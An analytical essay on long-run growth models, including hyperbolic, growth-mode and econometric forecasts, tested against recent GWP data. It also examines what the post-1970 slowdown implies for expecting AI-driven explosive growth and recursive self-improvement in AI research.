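Under steady growth, the outcome was about eight times as probable as under the preferred fit. The exact ratio depends on the final GWP figures and on ignoring uncertainty about the parameters. Most of the preferred fit's loss comes from the width of its distribution. Even if its median had been exactly right, it would have given this range a probability of only about 12%. The version with annual data does better on both width and median because it has smaller shocks and a lower starting growth rate, but it still clearly loses to steady growth.

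A factor of eight should meaningfully change the view of someone who was undecided between the two forecasts. It should matter less to someone choosing between steady and hyperbolic growth in general, because nothing in the hyperbolic equation requires such large shocks. With initial growth of 3.5% and a B of 0.55, the adjusted hyperbolic model would have had GWP rising 25% by 2025, compared with 23% under steady growth. Six years is too short to distinguish those two forecasts because they diverge slowly. The adjusted model implies growth of about 4.4% in 2030 and 5% in 2035, when GWP would be about 13% above the steady path. If growth is still around 3% in the mid-2030s, the adjusted model will have failed in the same way as the original.

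### Rival models: exponential modes

Hanson reports a long-range backtest of his model of separate growth modes. In its simpler version, GWP is the sum of four exponential terms. Output doubles every 230,000 years in the hunting term, every 860 years in the farming term and every 15 years in the industry term, and a fourth term with a 58-year doubling time bridges farming and industry. The fit's average error is 1.8%, compared with 10% for his best hyperbola. The comparison gives the growth-modes model some advantage, because it has eight free constants and a hyperbola has three.

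To check how robust his forecasts were, Hanson fitted his model of successive exponential growth modes using only data up to 1900. It forecast that GWP would grow 35-fold between 1900 and 2000, and in his data it grew 37-fold. A hyperbolic model would have done far worse on this test. Roodman's preferred parameters, applied to GWP in 1900, give a median rise of only about 3.6-fold over the century. The actual rise in Roodman's data was about 17-fold, which would be near the 96th percentile of that forecast.

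The two figures for actual growth differ because De Long, whose data Hanson used, added a fourfold rise in output between 1800 and 2000 to allow for better and more varied goods. If he spread that rise evenly, it doubles the growth factor for the twentieth century, which accounts for nearly all of the difference between 17 and 37. The adjustment applies both before and after the cutoff, so it doesn't invalidate Hanson's test. But it adds the same smooth growth to both periods, which makes the later one easier to forecast from the earlier one.

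The 35-fold forecast also calls for caution because it comes from one cutoff and one horizon. In the full fit, the industrial term didn't become the largest until 1903, so with data ending in 1900 its estimate rests on a few nineteenth-century data points. The version Hanson prefers, which has three modes and lets each transition be sharp or gradual, did worse. In the full fit, the change from hunting to farming is sharp and the change to industry is very gradual. With data up to 1900, this version forecast 22-fold growth. It put the industrial mode's doubling time at 6.4 years, close to the 6.3 years from the full data, but dated the transition to about 2060 instead of 2020. Hanson concludes that the model's estimates of growth rates are more reliable than its estimates of timing.

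Since 2000 both versions have forecast too much growth. In the simple version, output doubles every 15 years, or grows about 4.7% a year. In Roodman's series, output took 19 years to double from its 2000 level, and by 2025 it was about 2.4 times as large as in 2000, compared with a forecast of 3.2 times. Without De Long's allowance for better goods, about 0.7% a year, the forecast falls to 2.7 times, a modest error over 25 years. The preferred version, like the hyperbolic model, forecast an acceleration that didn't happen. Its growth rate is a weighted average of the rates for farming and industry, and the weight on industry is still rising, so Hanson's estimates imply growth of about 5% in 2000 and nearly 6% in 2025.

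### Rival models: long-horizon econometrics

*An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics* (Müller, Stock and Watson, 2019) forecasts GDP per person for 113 countries over the next 50 and 100 years, mainly to help estimate the costs of climate change. It models each country's income as a common growth path, which in the past has followed the average income of rich countries, plus the country's distance from that path. In the model, a country typically takes more than two centuries to close half of that distance. The data run from 1900 to 2017, and the method filters out fluctuations shorter than about 15 years.

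Müller and colleagues' median forecast for average growth in income per person, weighting countries by population, is 2.0% a year over the next century, with a 67% interval from 1.1% to 3.0%. Over a hundred years, income per person would triple at the low end of that interval and grow nineteenfold at the high end. The interval's width depends partly on how much the long-run growth rate is assumed to drift. The data contain little information about this, so the researchers had to choose a plausible range. Scaling that range up by half changed the interval to 0.7% to 3.1%, and scaling it down by half changed it to 1.5% to 2.9%.

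They tested the model by fitting it to data that ended in 1977, 1987 or 1997 and forecasting average growth over the next 20 to 40 years. For each country, they calculated the percentile of the forecast distribution at which its actual position relative to the common path fell. If the model were right, a quarter of the countries should fall in each quarter of the distribution.

| Data end in | Years ahead | Countries in the bottom quarter | p-value |
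|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 20 | 57% | 0.01 |
| 1977 | 30 | 50% | 0.06 |
| 1977 | 40 | 46% | 0.14 |
| 1987 | 20 | 30% | 0.42 |
| 1987 | 30 | 27% | 0.83 |
| 1997 | 20 | 12% | 0.47 |

The forecasts from 1977 were too optimistic, as Müller and colleagues acknowledge, and the later ones were reasonably good. In all six cases the common path grew more slowly than the median forecast, at between the 20th and 41st percentiles of the forecast distribution. They see no evidence of a fault in that, and six overlapping periods can't provide much evidence. Still, their conventional model erred in the same direction as the hyperbolic model, though its forecast from 1977 was off by much less.

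The table compares all of these forecasts with the outcome for the years since 2019. The entries for income per person include population growth of just under 1% a year. The rows for exponential modes use their original doubling times, which include De Long's adjustment. Removing it would lower the forecast rises to about 27% and 34%.

| Forecast | Rise in GWP, 2019 to 2025 | Growth rate in 2025 |
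|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, starting from 7% | about 60% | 9% |
| Exponential modes, preferred version | 40% | 6% |
| Exponential modes, sum of four terms | 32% | 5% |
| Hyperbolic, fitted to annual data | 32% | 5% |
| Hyperbolic, starting from 3.5% | 25% | 4% |
| Steady growth of 3.5% | 23% | 3.5% |
| Steady growth of 3% | 19% | 3% |
| Income per person plus population | 19% | 3% |
| Actual | about 19% | 3.5% |

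The exact match with steady 3% growth is partly luck, because the pandemic lowered the total and growth in most other years was above 3%. The forecast of income per person looks 50 and 100 years ahead. It also averages countries' growth rates, weighted by population, which isn't quite the same as growth in world income per person. So six years in line with the forecast are weak evidence for it.

The conventional forecasts have a more general advantage in these tests. In Müller and colleagues' model, growth always tends to return to an average of about 1.9% a year, so explosive growth has practically no probability. This can't hurt the model's score in a period when growth never accelerated, but it would in a test covering the industrial revolution. Someone in 1820 who expected growth to continue at the average rate since 1700 would have forecast a GWP of about $1.2 trillion for 1913, but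 the actual figure was $2.8 trillion. The hyperbolic model, with Roodman's preferred parameters, would have done only slightly better, with a median forecast of $1.3 trillion.

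## Does an explanation of the slowdown rescue the model?

Hyperbolic models have forecast too much growth since about 1970, but their defenders can try to explain what interrupted the pattern. Five common explanations are that richer people had fewer children, population approached a ceiling, a burst of catch-up growth ended, statisticians missed a growing share of output, or acceleration paused and will resume. Any of these can be made to fit the slowdown after the fact, so each also needs to make another prediction that could prove false. The fall in fertility does best on this test, though one of its predictions has already failed.

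### Falling fertility

Demographers had an explanation for the slowdown before it happened. According to Federico and Tena (2023), Frank Notestein in 1945 interpreted the surge in world population as a temporary disequilibrium between an old regime of high mortality and fertility and a modern one in which both are low. On this view, population growth would slow once birth rates had followed death rates down. Federico and Tena also find that the surge began before its supposed causes, medical progress and economic growth. This timing casts doubt on the standard account of how the surge began, but not on the prediction that it would end.

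Growth theorists added an explanation of the slowdown to hyperbolic models only later. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, drops two assumptions of his simple hyperbolic model, in which incomes never rise above subsistence. In the fuller version, population takes time to grow, and its growth rate rises with income up to a point and then falls.

The slowdown then follows from the acceleration. If land accounts for a third of output, population has to grow about three times as fast as technology to keep incomes flat. When technology improves by 0.1% a year, population has to grow by only 0.3%. But more people produce more ideas, so technology speeds up. Once technology improves by 2% a year, population would have to grow by 6%, about three times the fastest rate world population has ever reached. Incomes therefore rise, and once they are high enough, people have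 fewer children and population growth falls.

Kremer thinks the restrictive assumptions of Lee's earlier model limit how well it can match the recent fall in population growth, but Roodman views the model more favorably.

*Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999, published in a journal in 2001) derives the fall in fertility from how people divide their time between work, which pays for consumption, and raising children. Very poor people spend most of their wage on survival, so a higher wage leaves them much more to spend on everything else, including children. For rich people, survival takes little of the wage, and the main effect of a higher wage is that they give up more consumption when they spend time with children. Fertility therefore rises and then falls as wages grow.

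Jones estimated this relationship from six points. Three are actual rates of world population growth, for 1875–1900, the 1960s and the 1980s. The others are rough guesses, such as growth of 0.7% at an income of $20,000 in 1990 dollars. The slowdown was thus partly an input to the model, but the model's predictions for later years are a fair test. World output per person is now about $10,600 in the same dollars. At that income, Jones's published constants give population growth of about 1.4% a year, compared with an actual 0.83%. His curve falls to 0.83% only at an income of about $19,000. The model correctly predicted that population growth would fall, but fertility has fallen much faster than we would expect from incomes alone.

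The model also matches the past population record exactly only because Jones adds two shocks. The more important one is a change in the share of output that goes to inventors, which he treats as a measure of property rights. In his simulation, the number of new ideas per year rises by a factor of about 110,000 between 25,000 BCE and the twentieth century. Population growth accounts for a factor of 108, the effect of existing ideas on the discovery of new ones for a factor of 4, and the larger share for inventors for a factor of 245. If this is right, much of the past acceleration came from an institutional change that can't continue indefinitely, because no share of output can exceed 100%. That would make the end of acceleration easier to explain, but it would also mean that population feedback explains less of the earlier record.

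### Why growth could become steady

Falling fertility explains why population growth slowed, but not why output per person has kept growing at a steady rate. Davidson explains the steady growth with the semi-endogenous growth model, in which steady progress requires a steadily growing number of researchers. He argues that their number has grown roughly exponentially. Before the late nineteenth century, more output also led to more people, so the same theory covers both the acceleration before 1900 and the steady growth since.

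Kremer shows that one set of constants can do this. His research equation has one exponent for the number of people and another for how existing technology affects further progress. He chose them so that population growth is proportional to population when incomes are at subsistence, and technology grows 2% a year when population grows 1%. This gives exponents of 6/5 and 2/5. With two exponents and two conditions he was bound to find a solution, so the match isn't evidence for the theory, but the theory does make forecasts once the exponents are set.

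The table shows the growth in income per person that would eventually follow if population growth stayed at each rate. The last column uses the constants from Jones's simulation without shocks.

| Population growth per year | Eventual income growth, Kremer's constants | Eventual income growth, Jones's constants |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% (world, 1960s) | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| 1.0% | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| 0.83% (world, 2026) | 1.4% | 1.0% |
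| 0.5% (UN projection for 2046) | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

These are long-run rates, and growth approaches them slowly. With Kremer's constants and population growth of 1%, closing half the gap takes almost sixty years. A rising share of researchers in the population can also keep growth higher for a while. But if the theory is right, growth at the frontier should eventually fall well below the 1.7% that the United States has averaged since 1820. A theory of steady growth with no link to population wouldn't predict this decline.

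Scott Alexander's 2019 essay popularized a version of this argument. He says that the old economy reliably turned money into researchers, because more money meant more food and more food meant more people. Industrial economies turned money into machines instead, and "tractors can't invent things". His graph shows how long the world economy took to double, plotted against the number of years before 2020 on a logarithmic scale. This scale gives the last sixty years as much width as the 3,500 years before them, which makes the change look more sudden than it was. Measuring from 2100 instead would shrink those sixty years to about a seventh of that width. The graph would still show that GWP growth stopped accelerating, but less dramatically.

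### The order of events

If falling fertility ended the acceleration, population growth should have slowed before frontier growth did. Instead, frontier growth had stopped accelerating by about 1900, when world population was growing at about 0.8% a year. That rate then more than doubled and peaked only in the 1960s. World population nearly tripled between 1875 and 1970, with no matching rise in the rate of progress at the frontier.

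Davidson dates the demographic transition to around 1880, when fertility in the richer countries began to fall even as incomes rose. That date fits the timing of frontier growth much better. But using it means counting only people in rich countries as potential inventors, whereas the account of earlier history counts every farmer in the world. The two could be consistent if modern research requires long schooling that most of the world lacked until recently. But this would add schooling as another condition in the theory, and the theory's advocates would have to show that schooling explains growth independently of the slowdown.

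The richer countries don't fit easily either. American output per person has grown at a steady rate for two centuries while population growth has fallen. In a semi-endogenous model, something must have offset that fall almost exactly. A rising share of people in research or researchers in other countries could have done so, but the model doesn't explain why the offset was so close.

Kremer's model predicts that when population growth starts to fall, technology growth will keep rising for a while, because the effects of earlier population growth take time to arrive, and that income growth will therefore speed up. This prediction has probably failed. If technology was improving by 2% a year in 1950, then with Kremer's constants and actual world population growth, the rate would have reached about 2.8% in the 1990s, and growth in income per person would have risen from about 1.4% to 2.3%. Nothing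 like this happened at the frontier, and Kremer noted that productivity growth had been constant or falling since the war. He could avoid the failure by counting only the population of the richer countries, but then the world's demographic transition would not explain why frontier growth stopped accelerating.

### Whether ideas need people

The argument also assumes that acceleration can't continue without the population feedback. Roodman's theoretical model shows that this depends on the inputs to research. People produce ideas in Kremer's and Jones's models, but Roodman's model invests a share of output in research, so an economy can buy more of it without more people. His model still explodes even though better technology lowers fertility in it.

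Suppose output in such an economy rises permanently by 1%, so the economy invests 1% more in capital, skills and technology. If this investment eventually raises output by more than a further 1%, each round of growth is larger than the last and the economy explodes, whereas if the further increase is less than 1%, each round is smaller. The table gives this further increase for Roodman's illustrative constants, under two assumptions about how hard ideas are to find.

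| How much 1% more research spending eventually raises technology | Population responds to output | Population doesn't respond to output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67% (Roodman's illustration) | 1.57% | 1.29% |
| 0.25% (estimate from US data, 1930–2015) | 1.15% | 0.86% |

Under Roodman's illustrative assumption, the economy would still accelerate after the population feedback ended. Under the second assumption, adapted from work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, growth is explosive with the feedback and steady without it. Davidson concedes that hyperbolic growth is possible with a fixed population, but thinks the constants it requires are hard to reconcile with the last hundred years.

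But the American estimate in the second row corresponds to a scale effect of only about 0.13, even with the population feedback, and the long-run acceleration of GWP requires at least 0.4. So if Roodman's description of research is right, the same constants can't explain both periods, and ideas must also have become harder to find. Roodman sees no clear sign of this over the longer record. If people are instead the essential input to research, as Kremer and Jones assume, the lapse of the feedback is enough by itself to explain the slowdown.

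Some evidence from outside the population record supports the link from people to ideas. Kremer compares societies that had no contact with one another and finds that those with larger initial populations had faster technological change and faster population growth. The same test doesn't work for modern countries because they share ideas. He points out that Belgium is rich because it can use technology invented elsewhere, and that it has access to the work of at least as many inventors as a more populous poor country does.

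### A ceiling on population

Some researchers explain the slowdown as the approach to a physical limit. Taagepera (2014), in *A world population growth model*, proposes a model with three linked parts. More people improve technology, better technology raises the number of people the Earth can support, and population grows towards that number. The number itself has a final maximum because land is finite. He could not solve these equations directly, so he fitted a formula that behaves in roughly the same way:

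$$P(t) = \frac{3.83 \text{ billion}}{\left[\ln\left(1.28 + e^{(1980 - t)/22.9}\right)\right]^{0.70}}$$

Long before 1980, the exponential term is enormous and the 1.28 makes no difference, so the formula is a hyperbola that would go to infinity in 1980. Later the exponential term shrinks towards zero, leaving only the 1.28, and population levels off at 10.2 billion. The formula matches population estimates from the year 400 to 2010 to within 9%, except between 1200 and 1400.

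Taagepera had data up to 2010, so only the years since then test his formula. It gives population growth of 0.84% in 2026, and the actual figure is 0.83%. Its population for that year, 8.04 billion, is about 3% too low, mostly because his starting figures were lower than the UN's. This is a good forecast over sixteen years, although ordinary demographic projections did about as well. For 2020, the average projection he lists was slightly closer to the actual population than his formula was.

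The evidence for Taagepera's explanation is much weaker than the evidence for his curve. If a shortage of land or food had slowed population growth, living standards should have suffered as the limit approached. Instead, output per person rose about 4.5-fold between 1950 and 2019, while births per woman halved, from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. This is the pattern Kremer describes, in which population growth falls because people get richer. Taagepera's model also doesn't cover output, so it can't explain why GWP growth stopped accelerating.

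The formula also fails to fit most of the long record. For 10,000 BCE it gives 47 million people, about thirteen times the usual estimate. Taagepera suspects that some basic factor changed around the year 200. He also dates the departure from hyperbolic growth to soon after 1900, when there were only 1.6 billion people, long before the population neared his ceiling. Estimates of the ceiling vary widely, and an earlier model he discusses projected 17 billion.

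Kapitza's curve needs no assumption about food or land. It makes the number of people added each year symmetrical around its peak:

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = \frac{C}{(t_c - t)^2 + \tau^2}$$

Far from the year of peak growth, $t_c$, the constant $\tau$ hardly matters and the curve is nearly a hyperbola. By symmetry, population in the peak year is half its eventual maximum. The world had 6.2 billion people in 2000, Kapitza's later choice for the peak year, so the maximum would be a little over 12 billion. If the world added 85 million people in the peak year, as Taagepera's formula implies for 2002, the curve would give 8.2 billion in 2026 and 10.4 billion in 2085. The UN's central projection peaks at 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then declines. Kapitza's curve therefore can't be distinguished from ordinary projections until late this century, when it continues to rise.

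A saturation curve can fit the end of hyperbolic population growth very well without supporting the hyperbolic theory, because any smooth curve that bends at the right time will fit. The useful prediction is what happens after the peak. A ceiling implies that population levels off, while fertility that stays below replacement implies that it shrinks.

### The end of catch-up growth

The postwar boom makes the later slowdown in GWP growth look larger than it was. From 1950, catch-up in Japan and many other countries temporarily made world output per person grow faster than the frontier. The table shows this gap, taking 1.7% as the frontier rate. Jones calculated the world growth rates up to the 1980s from other economists' data, and the later ones are GWP growth minus population growth.

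| Decade | Growth in world output per person | Difference from 1.7% | Extra GWP growth needed to match the hyperbolic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 3.1% | +1.4 | −2.9 |
| 1970s | 2.1% | +0.4 | −1.0 |
| 1980s | 1.3% | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| 1990s | 1.6% | −0.1 | +1.0 |
| 2000s | 2.6% | +0.9 | +1.0 |
| 2010s | 2.4% | +0.7 | +2.4 |

Catch-up growth accounts for much of the 1960s boom and its end. It faded in the 1970s and 1980s and returned in the 2000s, mainly because of China. Jones's figures show that the boom followed a long period of falling behind, since world output per person grew only 0.88% a year between 1850 and 1950.

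If slow growth after the boom was only a return to the hyperbolic model's long-run path, growth should have sped up once GWP was back near that path, as it was by 2019. Instead, growth has averaged about 3% since then, less than half the rate the model implies.

Removing catch-up growth from the data makes the problem worse. If every country had grown at the frontier rate, world growth would have been 1.7% plus population growth. That gives about 2.5% in the first two decades of the twentieth century, 3.7% in the 1960s and 2.5% today. The rise and fall come entirely from population growth, and growth is no faster now than it was more than a century ago. So catch-up explains why GWP seemed to keep accelerating until the 1960s, and why the break in GWP came much later than the break in frontier growth.

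### Output that statisticians miss

Official figures probably understate growth, because they don't fully capture better and more varied goods. The economist William Nordhaus argued this in 1997, and De Long's GWP series includes an allowance for it. Over time, the missing growth can add up to a large gap in the level of output. Jones notes that measured American output per person is perhaps ten times what it was 125 years earlier, but the true increase would be more than thirtyfold if the figures missed one percentage point of growth a year.

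But a constant undercount adds the same amount to growth in every period, so it can't turn steady growth into acceleration. The undercount would have to increase to restore the hyperbolic curve. The last column of the table above shows how much extra growth is needed in each decade. It equals the growth rate that Roodman's fitted model implies for actual GWP at the start of the decade, minus measured GWP growth over the decade. The implied rate rises from 2.1% in 1960 to 6.0% in 2010. Statisticians would have had to overstate growth by nearly 3 percentage points a year in the 1960s, get it about right in the early 1980s, and understate it by 2.4 points a year in the 2010s.

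The total undercount needed to rescue the model is also implausibly large. The fitted model's median forecast from 1980 was more than twice the measured GWP of 2019. If that forecast were right, the figures would be missing more than half of world output in 2019. They would have understated growth by an average of about 2 percentage points a year since 1980, almost three times De Long's allowance of 0.7 points.

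The same problem affects older figures. Electric light, anaesthetics and railways improved lives in ways that output statistics captured poorly, and Roodman points out that goods also became better and more varied between 800 and 1800. Correcting the earlier figures would raise past growth too, and so raise the growth that the model predicts for today. Roodman's model forecast an earlier blow-up with De Long's series than with Roodman's own data, although the two series also differ in other ways. Davidson's loose impression is that the corrections economists have tried, including estimates of what people would pay for free services such as email, are far too small to close the gap between recent growth and the model's predictions.

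Mismeasured output also can't explain the slowdown in population growth, because the census counts people whatever the quality of the goods they buy.

### A long pause

Roodman finds it hard to rule out completely that steady growth is a "temporary, century-scale deviation" from accelerating growth, because economists have no simple theory of why frontier growth should be steady. In 1993, Kremer similarly allowed that temporary factors might explain the stability of productivity growth since World War II. More than thirty years later, frontier growth hasn't begun to accelerate.

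Population estimates show earlier pauses in growth. Taagepera's average of published estimates puts world population at 214 million in the year 1 and 198 million in 400. In Kremer's data, population did not grow between 1200 and 1300 and then fell during the Black Death. Growth resumed after both episodes and eventually became faster than before.

The present pause is much longer than the earlier ones when measured in doublings. In the first centuries CE, population was doubling about once every 1,200 years, so a pause of 400 years lasted about a third of a doubling. GWP has doubled more than two and a half times since 1970. Growth in the earlier episodes also stopped or reversed, as it would after a plague or the collapse of an empire. The world economy has had no comparable shock in the last fifty years and has grown at a steady rate.

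The claim that the slowdown is a pause can't be tested unless it includes a cause or an expected length. Someone could have made it in 1980 and could make it again in 2080. If growth paused because output no longer leads to more people, the pause should last until output leads to more people again, or to something that can do their work. But then the lapse of the feedback from output to population explains the slowdown.

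### What remains of the hyperbolic model

| Explanation | Available before the slowdown? | What else it predicts | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling fertility | Yes in demography, no in hyperbolic models | Population growth keeps falling; frontier growth rises for a time, then fades | Held; probably failed; too early to tell |
| Ceiling on population | Only in general terms | Population levels off without shrinking | Too early to tell, but rising incomes count against the mechanism |
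| End of catch-up | Yes in general terms | GWP growth speeds up once it is back on the curve | Failed |
| Unmeasured output | No | The undercount grows rapidly after 1980 | No good evidence |
| Pause | No | Nothing until someone gives a cause or a length | Untestable |

Only the explanation that the population feedback lapsed both keeps the hyperbolic mechanism and makes risky new predictions. It deserves some credit for predicting that population growth would keep falling, but the fall was already under way when Lee, Kremer and Jones wrote. A more distinctive prediction is that frontier growth will fade as the number of researchers stops growing, but testing this could take several decades.

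If the explanation is right, the hyperbolic equation describes growth only while more output leads to more people. The fitted value of 0.55 for the scale effect then roughly measures how strong this feedback was in the past, but it also reflects one-off changes such as better property rights and more education. It no longer shows how fast growth should be rising. That is why Davidson trusts semi-endogenous forecasts by default and would return to Roodman's model only if output limited population again.

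The conditional model also gives no blow-up date. Such a date assumes that the feedback operates continuously from now on, but output per person has been rising for decades without leading to more births. Forecasting explosive growth would first require forecasting when the feedback will return, and the GWP and population records don't contain that information.

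## What does the slowdown imply for expecting AI to speed up growth?

The slowdown removes most of the reason to use the long-run growth record to predict when AI might speed up growth, but it doesn't show that AI can't do so. How useful the record still is depends on why growth stopped accelerating. If the cause was bad luck, the hyperbolic model's forecast still stands. If the model was wrong, the forecast has no basis. If the model depended on more output leading to more people, which no longer happens, the record shows what might follow if AI restored that link, but not when AI would restore it.

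### If the slowdown is noise

In this case explosive growth is the default. Roodman's preferred fit to historical GWP, restarted from the 2025 level, gives an underlying growth rate of about 8% and a median blow-up date of about 2050, three years later than his estimate from data through 2019. Growth would reach 30% a year in the mid-2040s.

Some people use this forecast to predict AI itself. They argue that the long record points to explosive growth within a few decades and that only AI could plausibly cause it, so AI powerful enough to do so is probably coming by then. Davidson thinks this reasoning is unreliable, partly because the forecast date has kept moving later and the fitted model starts from too high a growth rate. His main objection is that the curve assumes more output leads to more people, so it can't be used to predict when AI will restore a similar link.

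If the slowdown was bad luck, growth should recover to about 8% within a few years, with or without AI. Anyone who instead expects growth of about 3% until AI transforms the economy is assuming that something other than luck is holding growth down, and in that case the fitted date no longer applies.

Roodman doesn't defend the date either, and his own view is much less definite than his model's central forecast. He treats the projected infinity as a sign that the world economy is unstable, because any system that grows faster as it gets larger can diverge far from its current path. The result could be an explosion, a collapse or some mixture, and he mentions an AI dystopia as one form of collapse. In his reply to Garfinkel, he also put significant weight on the possibility that growth accelerates in episodes, all of which are over.

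### If the model is wrong

A refuted model gives us neither a date for acceleration nor a reason to expect it, so a forecast of AI-driven growth has to rest on how AI would work. But steady growth isn't a safe assumption either. Garfinkel doubts that one equation with a few fixed constants could describe ten thousand years of history. He concedes that his richer account leaves us more ignorant about the future, but thinks that ignorance may be the right conclusion. Christiano replied that even "maybe, maybe not" is a big change for someone who assumed that the next few decades would resemble the last few, and he takes it as a reason to look at what is happening in technology.

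Past transitions give a very rough base rate. GWP has doubled about 15.5 times since 10,000 BCE, and growth has moved to a much faster mode once or twice in that time, depending on whether we count the start of farming. At 3% growth, the world economy will double about once more by 2050, so the base rate per doubling would imply a chance of roughly 7% to 14% of another transition by then. If we count calendar years instead, the chance is well under 1%. The base rate is therefore of little use until we decide which unit matters, and counting doublings makes most sense if size drives growth, which critics of the hyperbolic model deny.

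Karnofsky claims that his case for taking AI-driven growth seriously would survive if the hyperbolic account of history turned out to be wrong. On Cold Takes, he says that he uses the historical record to support the idea that a feedback loop can accelerate growth, and to answer critics who say that an AI-driven explosion would break a pattern of constant growth and so needs exceptionally strong evidence. If history were instead a series of separate growth modes, the support for the feedback loop would be weaker, but he could still answer the critics, because growth would not have been constant over the long run either way. Hanson's extrapolation of the modes also implies dramatic growth. Even if the next mode had what he calls a "slow" doubling time of two years, output would grow by about 41% a year.

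I would base what remains of Karnofsky's case on theory, as he does. He says that most growth models imply explosive growth if AI can do all the work of both research and production, and he thinks automating research alone would probably be enough. This argument depends on whether ideas get harder to find faster than AI can add researchers, not on ancient GWP. The long-run record can't settle that question if the hyperbolic account of the record is wrong.

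### If the feedback has lapsed

If growth accelerated only while more output led to more people, AI could bring the acceleration back by doing the work of people. More output would pay for more AI workers, who would produce more ideas, which would raise output. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how this changes the standard equation for research, which Jones introduced in 1995:

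$$\dot{A} = \delta L^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the level of technology, $\dot{A}$ is its increase per year, $L$ is the number of researchers and $\delta$ is their productivity. The exponent $\lambda$ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work, and $\beta$ is above 0 because ideas get harder to find. Dividing by $A$ gives a growth rate of $\delta L^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$. With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows toward zero as technology improves.

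Now suppose AI does all the research and $A$ measures how efficiently AI software uses computing power. The amount of research labor is then $L = CA$, where $C$ is the amount of computing power, and the growth rate becomes

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \delta C^{\lambda}A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

This is the hyperbolic equation again, with a scale effect of $\lambda - \beta$. If $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, growth accelerates even if computing power stays constant. If $\lambda$ is smaller, growth fades unless computing power keeps increasing.

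We can't infer the value of $\lambda - \beta$ for AI research from the population record. The historical scale effect of 0.55 came from a loop that ran through harvests and births, and Davidson lists several ways an AI loop would differ. People can copy an AI system, which may need far fewer resources than a human worker, and making AI smarter may be easier or harder than educating people. People may also refuse to hand over some tasks. But he thinks Roodman's unadjusted model is informative about how fast the economy could grow if the population were as large as output could support. So the 8% rate is a rough guide to the old loop's strength at today's scale, not a forecast.

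Ord, like Li and colleagues, finds that growth can't become infinite in finite time if each trip around the loop takes a fixed time. He also shows that even without a delay, growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. If $\dot{A} = A\log A$, for example, the growth rate is $\log A$, which rises forever but is finite at every date. An economy on such a path would still eventually reach explosive growth, which only means 30% a year.

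### Diminishing returns

The philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, doubts that any such loop could keep accelerating. He is disputing the claim that self-improving AI will become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, not a forecast of GWP, but his main objection applies to both. He argues that research gets harder as the easy discoveries are used up, and that AI researchers would face the same problem. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell 18-fold, and chips kept improving only because companies spent vastly more on research.

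Thorstad also cites the 1960 population forecast as a warning against assuming that a fast trend will continue. The warning is fair, but population growth slowed mostly because richer people chose to have fewer children, and that cause has no equivalent in AI systems. An AI feedback loop would have to fail for another reason, such as a shortage of chips or electricity, or work that only people can do. Thorstad calculates that if AI could do nine-tenths of a process instantly but couldn't speed up the rest, the whole process would be only ten times faster.

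Diminishing returns alone don't rule out acceleration. Kremer's constants, for example, imply that ideas get harder to find, yet growth in his model accelerates for as long as more output leads to more people. Acceleration depends on whether the number of researchers grows fast enough to compensate. Thorstad acknowledges that Roodman and Davidson build diminishing returns into their models. His objection is strongest against growth that continues over many orders of magnitude. With a scale effect of 0.55, world output would rise about 50-fold as growth went from 3.5% to 30%, which is a large increase but much smaller than the ones he has in mind.

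### Is AI research accelerating itself yet?

The most direct evidence on the new loop comes from AI research, where companies already use AI to build better AI. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask how much a gain in AI capability speeds up the research that produces the next gain. They call the loop self-sustaining if AI progress would accelerate even with no growth in human researchers or computing power. This requires that

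$$\text{return to research} \times \text{research gain from capability} \times \text{capability gain from efficiency} > 1$$

Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage rise in one quantity that follows from a 1% rise in another. They estimate two of the factors:

- The return to research is the eventual rise in the efficiency of AI algorithms from 1% more research effort. Both efficiency and effort have roughly tripled each year, so they set it at 1. The comparable estimate for the whole American economy is about 0.25.
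- For capability, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A 1% gain in efficiency raises the score by about 0.065 points, which makes the factor 6.5 on their scale.

The loop therefore sustains itself if one more point on the index raises research productivity by at least $1/6.5$, or about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain per point by comparing two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Multiplying 0.09 by 6.5 gives a loop strength of about 0.6, so each improvement leads to another a little over half as large, and the improvements die out.

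This is a reasonable first estimate, but it could easily be wrong in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a twofold gain would cut the estimate to about 4% per point. But 9% is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight of the 16 points, the recent figure would be about 17%, which is above the threshold. The threshold also depends on how fast algorithms improve. The table shows the threshold for several published estimates that the paper lists, assuming research effort grows threefold a year.

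| Estimated yearly improvement in AI algorithms | Gain in research productivity needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times (small models, initial training only) | 42% |
| 2.5 times (largest models, initial training only) | 18% |
| 3 times (the paper's choice) | 15% |
| 3.5 times (all stages of training) | 13% |
| 10 times (all stages, a 2026 estimate) | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the loop would already be self-sustaining at 9%. But research effort may recently have grown faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal AI coding had risen 100-fold in six months. In a note from METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, two of the paper's co-authors call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

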